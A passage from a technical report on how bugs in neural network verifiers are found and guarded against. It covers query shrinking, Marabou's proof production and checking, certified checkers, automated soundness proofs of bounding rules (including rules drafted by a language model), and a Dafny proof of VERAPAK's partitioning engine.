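After a query is shrunk, someone still has to find the bug. Elsaleh and Katz don't identify the cause of any of the 13 failures, report that a developer fixed one, or measure how much time shrinking saves a developer. Smaller queries plausibly make debugging easier, especially given the experience with SMT solvers, but this benefit is untested for neural network verifiers.

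There is little sign that developers have adopted DelBugV, although its code is public. The Hebrew University's research database shows one citation of Elsaleh and Katz in Scopus, an index of academic papers. Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper describing Marabou doesn't cite DelBugV, even though Katz co-wrote that paper and the DelBugV experiments included Marabou. Developers may still use the tool without writing about it.

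DelBugV still seems to be the only published reducer made for neural network verifiers. A later tool, GReduce, can shrink automatically generated deep-learning models. It reduced them to about a third of the size that Perses, a grammar-based reducer, did, in less than 1% of the time, but Ren and colleagues did not apply it to verifiers. Katz's group has since worked on removing unnecessary steps from the proofs that a verifier produces for its UNSAT answers (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*).

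Testers can also generate small queries from the start. Troxell and colleagues don't mention using an automatic reducer to trace the faulty "or". The recipe that exposed the bug can build networks with 50 inputs and as few as five neurons in each hidden layer. A tester who starts at that size and moves to larger networks only when the small ones stop revealing bugs will have much less to shrink.

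## Can mathematical proof remove the need to trust the verifier?

Tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't show that none are left. Researchers have tried to get stronger assurance from mathematical proof in two ways. A verifier can output a proof of each UNSAT answer for a simpler program to check, or researchers can prove in advance that the verifier, or part of it, never gives a wrong answer.

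Proving a verifier's individual answers correct is usually more practical than proving the whole verifier correct. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that proving the whole verifier is generally infeasible because developers have optimised verifiers so heavily for speed. If every answer comes with a proof, only the program that checks the proofs has to be correct, however many bugs the verifier contains.

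### A proof as a tree of cases

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added the first mechanism of this kind to Marabou. The proof has the same structure as Marabou's search. It branches wherever Marabou splits a query into two cases, and every branch ends in a leaf, a case that leads to a contradiction. If the leaves cover every possibility and all are contradictory, there is no counterexample.

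Suppose the verifier has to prove that y₁ stays below 6.5 in the small network from earlier. Since z₁ and z₂ are never negative, y₁ is simply z₁ + 3z₂. A tree with three leaves is enough:

| Case | Formula for y₁ | Largest possible y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| z₂ inactive | z₁ | 2 |
| z₂ active, z₁ inactive | 3(x₁ − x₂) | 6 |
| z₂ active, z₁ active | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6 |

The checker shouldn't have to discover this algebra for itself, so each leaf stores a short list of multipliers. In the last case, the network provides three equations, written here with everything on one side:

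x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0

z₁ + 3z₂ − y₁ = 0

The leaf stores the multipliers 1, 3 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results. The terms with z₁ and z₂ cancel, leaving

4x₁ − 2x₂ − y₁ = 0

But x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at least −1, and y₁ must be at least 6.5 in any counterexample. The left-hand side is therefore at most 4 + 2 − 6.5 = −0.5, so it can't be zero, and the case is impossible.

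Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers always exist when a linear case is impossible. Isac and colleagues use a version for equations AV = 0, where V is the list of variables and each variable has a lower and an upper bound. Either some V within the bounds satisfies all the equations, or there is a list of multipliers w for which wᵀAV is negative for every V within the bounds, but not both. The simplex algorithm only adds multiples of equations together, so Marabou can build w by recording those multiples as it runs.

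If the limit on y₁ were 5, the same multipliers would give 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, which is not negative, so the checker would reject the leaf. No other multipliers would work either, because the point (1, −1) would then satisfy every equation and bound. A bug could still make the verifier answer UNSAT, but the verifier could not produce a valid proof of that answer.

### What the checker has to do

In a real run, Marabou repeatedly tightens the bounds on its variables, often many thousands of times. Storing a proof of every new bound would use too much memory, and most of these bounds never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead have Marabou keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound. When a bound improves, Marabou updates that bound's list so that it derives the new bound from the original ones.

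Some deductions don't follow from an equation. For example, a ReLU's input is never greater than its output, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. The proof records such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule Marabou applied. The checker needs a list of permitted rules in advance, and a mistake in that list could let a false proof through.

The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then checks that every split covers both the active and inactive cases, every lemma follows a permitted rule, and the multipliers at every leaf give a contradiction. It never searches or divides, so it is much simpler than a verifier and less vulnerable to rounding errors.

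### The first results from Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries (45 networks with four properties each). Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per UNSAT query.

The checker rejected only 77 leaves, which came from 16 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver with sound arithmetic, which proved every one impossible in under 20 seconds. Marabou's UNSAT answers were therefore right, but the multipliers in its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding. This is reassuring about Marabou on ACAS Xu, though researchers had already used these networks to test verifiers for years.

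A rejected leaf also helps with debugging. It identifies the one case where the contradiction failed, so the developer doesn't have to search the whole tree.

Writing the proofs slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries. But these figures apparently leave out the largest drawback. Isac and colleagues had to switch off those of Marabou's many bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features.

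The method also requires piecewise-linear activation functions, so it does not cover sigmoid or tanh. It could not have caught the ten false proofs that the 2023 version of Marabou gave on a tanh network. In the original experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it began recording the proof. A bug in that step could change the query, and Marabou would then produce a valid proof about the changed query instead of the original.

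### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's checker is part of the same C++ program as the verifier and uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, which is both a functional programming language and a theorem prover. They could therefore run the checker and prove theorems about the same code, including its reliance on Farkas' lemma.

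Users of this checker no longer have to trust Marabou's search, linear solver or arithmetic. They still have to trust Imandra and know that the query given to the checker is the one they meant to ask.

Precise arithmetic also tends to be slower. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest writing the same checking algorithm in several languages, each with a different tradeoff between precision and speed. A developer might use a fast checker for everyday work and a certified one for the final version of a safety-critical network.

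Interest in proofs has spread beyond Marabou's developers. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) argues that bugs are inevitable in verification tools with more than 20,000 lines of code. Nguyen is one of the organisers of VNN-COMP and works at George Mason University, where NeuralSAT comes from.

### Which known faults would a proof expose?

How much a proof catches depends on how much the checker does for itself. The table applies this to faults from earlier sections.

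| Fault | Would checking the proof expose it? |
|---|---|
| A missing "+ 1" in a bound that leads to a false UNSAT | Yes, because no valid multipliers exist |
| A case lost after a split | Yes, because a branch of the tree is missing |
| The pooling bug | Only if the checker works out the pooling equations itself |
| Swapped rows and columns in a weight matrix | Only if the checker loads the network itself |
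| A misread property | Only if the checker reads the property itself |
| The faulty "or" | Only if the user requires a proof for every alternative |
| Rounding in the deployed network | No, because the proof is about real numbers |

The faulty "or" is on the list because Isac and colleagues consider only properties whose conditions are joined by "and". A property with nine alternatives would become nine separate queries, and the proofs would not cover the code that combines the nine answers.

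Marabou's built-in checker apparently receives the network after Marabou has loaded it, so the two programs would share any mistake in the importer. A checker with its own importer and parser would be safer, but it would be much larger and so harder to prove correct, especially because ONNX has no formal semantics to prove it against.

### Keeping proofs small

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five outputs, so encoding it takes at least 305 equations. If each of the 13,000 leaves in an average proof stored one multiplier per equation, the proof would contain about four million numbers. Proofs for larger networks can contain far more. No proof format is likely to avoid this problem completely, because if every true property had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

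Many proofs that verifiers produce are much longer than necessary. In 2025, Isac and colleagues traced which facts each contradiction depended on and deleted the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property on a smaller network instead. Their method uses CORA, which can remove a group of neurons with similar ranges and replace their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In the small network, it could remove z₁, which always lies between 0 and 2:

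y₁ = 3z₂ + (some number between 0 and 2)

This smaller network can produce every output of the original and some others. Its largest output is 8, which is enough to prove, without splitting on z₁, that y₁ stays below 8.5. It is too coarse to prove a limit of 6.5, so the method would have to put the neuron back and try again.

The complete proof has two parts. One shows that the smaller network meets the requirement, and an existing tool such as Marabou can write it. The other shows that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. To save time, any fast verifier can check the smaller network first, and the proof-writing tool needs to run only if the answer is UNSAT.

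An error in the paper's worked example shows why the proof about coverage matters. The merged neurons should add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the constraints written for Marabou have them add between −0.05 and 0.45. The requirement is that the output never falls below zero, and the remaining neurons contribute between 0.3 and 1.1. The output could therefore be as low as −0.25 with the correct interval, so these ranges don't settle whether the requirement holds. Marabou could still prove the requirement using the printed interval, which keeps the output at or above 0.25. A checker that recalculated the interval would reject that proof.

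Elboher and colleagues described the method as work in progress and had not implemented it, so nobody knows yet how much space or time it saves.

Proofs may also make verifiers faster. *PICID* (2025) uses them for clause learning, a standard technique in SAT solvers. A contradiction often depends on only some of the splits that led to it. In the small network, the contradiction for an inactive z₂ doesn't depend on z₁. A verifier that had split on z₁ first could learn this in one branch and skip the inactive z₂ case in the other. If the technique works well on large networks, developers will have a reason to produce proofs even when users don't ask for them.

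### Proving that a bounding rule is always sound

A verifier may apply the same bounding rule to thousands of neurons, so it makes sense to prove the rule correct once. ProveSound, the tool presented in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, does this for rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. It expresses a rule's soundness as a formula for Z3, an SMT solver, to check.

For the upper line on a ReLU, the question is whether there are any numbers l, u and x, with l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u, such that

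ReLU(x) > u(x − l)/(u − l)

For l < 0 < u, the ReLU never rises above the line u(x − l)/(u − l) at any x between l and u. If x is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the line is not below 0. If x is positive, the ReLU outputs x and the line exceeds x by −l(u − x)/(u − l), which can't be negative. Without its offset, the line is ux/(u − l), and a solver can find a violation such as l = −1, u = 3 and x = 3, where the ReLU outputs 3 but the line reaches only 2.25.

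Since l, u and x are variables, one proof covers every ReLU in every network. A weighted sum is harder because its number of terms depends on the size of the previous layer, so the guarantee applies only to layers below a chosen size.

ProveSound would catch an algebra mistake in a rule before anyone used it. Its users still have to trust Z3, in which researchers have found bugs, and the compiler that turns the rule into a program. The proof also assumes real-number arithmetic. The pooling bug was in auto_LiRPA's ordinary Python code, so ProveSound could have helped only if someone had first written the same faulty rule in ConstraintFlow.

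### Rules written by a language model

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* combines ProveSound with a large language model that generates the rules. One example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 for inputs below −3, 1 for inputs above 3, and a straight line in between. The researchers knew of no published rule for it that was sound for every input range and suited DeepPoly, a widely used form of linear bounds.

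The obvious upper bound for HardSigmoid, a straight line between the endpoints as in the ReLU rule, can be wrong. If x lies between −3 and 6, this line is (x + 3)/9. At x = 3 it gives only about 0.67, while HardSigmoid outputs 1.

The system gives the model a description of the function, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two examples of correct rules. The model generates several candidates, and a separate program checks their syntax and types. If a candidate has an error, a second model tries to repair it. ProveSound then tests the valid candidates. If none is sound, the system adds the one closest to being sound to the next prompt, along with an input on which it fails. The system stops when ProveSound accepts a rule or the attempts run out.

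The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the system accepts only rules that Z3 has proved sound. But a sound rule isn't necessarily useful. For example, "the output is at most 1" is sound for HardSigmoid on any range, but it would leave many queries undecided. The researchers report that their system's rules were as good as handwritten ones for common functions, and that it found precise rules for complicated functions that had none.

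### Certifiers small enough to prove correct

Tobler and colleagues could prove their whole Lipschitz certifier correct because it only has to compare the winning class's lead with L·ε, without splitting cases or calling an optimiser.

L is hard to calculate because it depends on how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which a program can only approximate. Power iteration, a common method, approaches that number from below. Suppose the true value of L is 2, but the program stops early at 1.9. With ε = 0.3 and a lead of 0.58, the program would certify the input because 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, which is less than the lead. The correct product is 0.6, so the certificate is unjustified. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the number from above, and computed it with exact fractions.

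Their proof doesn't cover rounding in the network itself, which caused the false certificates Murray found. The exact fractions are also too slow for large networks. Murray's version runs Gram iteration in double precision and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster.

Murray's proofs, written in the proof checker Rocq, take only some standard facts about matrices as axioms. They don't cover his Python program, so in that respect his certifier gives a weaker guarantee than Tobler and colleagues' does.

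Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. He checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems himself. This is a sensible division of labour, because Rocq rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether a definition describes what it is meant to describe.

### Proving one component of a larger verifier

Most verifiers are too large to prove correct in full, so some researchers have proved a single part correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) covers the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides up the input region. VERAPAK sends a region to another tool, such as ERAN. If that tool can't determine whether the property holds there, VERAPAK cuts the region into smaller boxes, searches them for counterexamples and puts the boxes back in the queue of regions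 to check.

The cutting procedure divides a region into d equal slices along its widest dimension, then cuts every slice along the next dimension. With d = 4, a region 10 units wide and 8 high becomes four strips, each 2.5 units wide, and then 16 boxes, each 2.5 by 2.

Davis and colleagues modelled the procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that every box lies inside the original region, that no two boxes overlap except at their edges, and that the boxes' volumes add up to the volume of the region. In the example, 16 boxes, each with an area of 5, add up to the full area of 80. If the procedure lost a box, the total would be too small.

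They also proved that the process must end. With real numbers, VERAPAK could keep cutting an undecided region forever. The proof works because floating-point numbers can't get arbitrarily close together. The smallest positive single-precision number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so a side of length 1 allows at most 149 halvings. Each box in the model has a counter of remaining cuts that goes down with every cut.

The model has about 400 lines, of which about 100 describe the procedure and the rest help Dafny prove it correct. Dafny checks the whole model in just over two minutes. But VERAPAK itself is written in Python and uses floating-point arithmetic, while the model's boxes have real-number edges.

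The published procedure can lose a point through rounding. Suppose one side of a box runs from 1 to the next single-precision number, 1 + 2⁻²³, and the procedure cuts it in half. The midpoint, 1 + 2⁻²⁴, rounds to 1. Both halves then run from 1 to 1, so neither contains the original upper end. The error affects only extremely thin boxes, so it is unlikely to matter in practice, but the theorem about the model rules it out entirely.

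To connect the model to the program, Davis and colleagues fuzzed the Python code with 100,000 random regions and checked each result against the properties they had proved. They found no violations, but their checks allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000 and so would not have detected a gap this small.

The proof also assumes that the outside verifier is right whenever it reports that a region is safe, so if ERAN returns a false UNSAT, VERAPAK will accept it. The model also assumes that the external library NumPy sorts the dimensions correctly, though the fuzzing tested this too. The proof covers a part of the verifier where a mistake would be serious, but nobody seems to have found one there in practice.

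Davis and colleagues contrast their work with the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, which Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented in 2026. Rocq-NN-Roll uses Rocq to verify hyperproperties, which compare several runs of the same network. It concentrates on the mathematics of the network, whereas the VERAPAK proof is about the software that organises the search. Users of Rocq-NN-Roll still have to trust Rocq and confirm that the network described in Rocq matches the one they deploy.

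### Why developers still need tests

Few verifiers can produce proofs, and those that do may have to sacrifice some speed. Marabou, whose proofs researchers have studied most, did not enter VNN-COMP in 2026. If the competition now required UNSAT proofs, which Ladner and colleagues treat as a longer-term goal, many entrants would probably have to give up the techniques that make them competitive, or withdraw.

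Proofs also leave gaps that only tests currently cover. Tests are needed to check whether the Python code behaves like the Dafny model, whether the importer loads the right weights, and whether the deployed network behaves like the one in the proof. A soundness proof doesn't rule out crashes, or "unknown" answers to queries the verifier should be able to settle.

The checkers also need testing, unless someone has proved them correct. The networks with hidden counterexamples are well suited to this, because a sound checker must reject any supposed proof of the properties those counterexamples violate, whichever verifier produced it.
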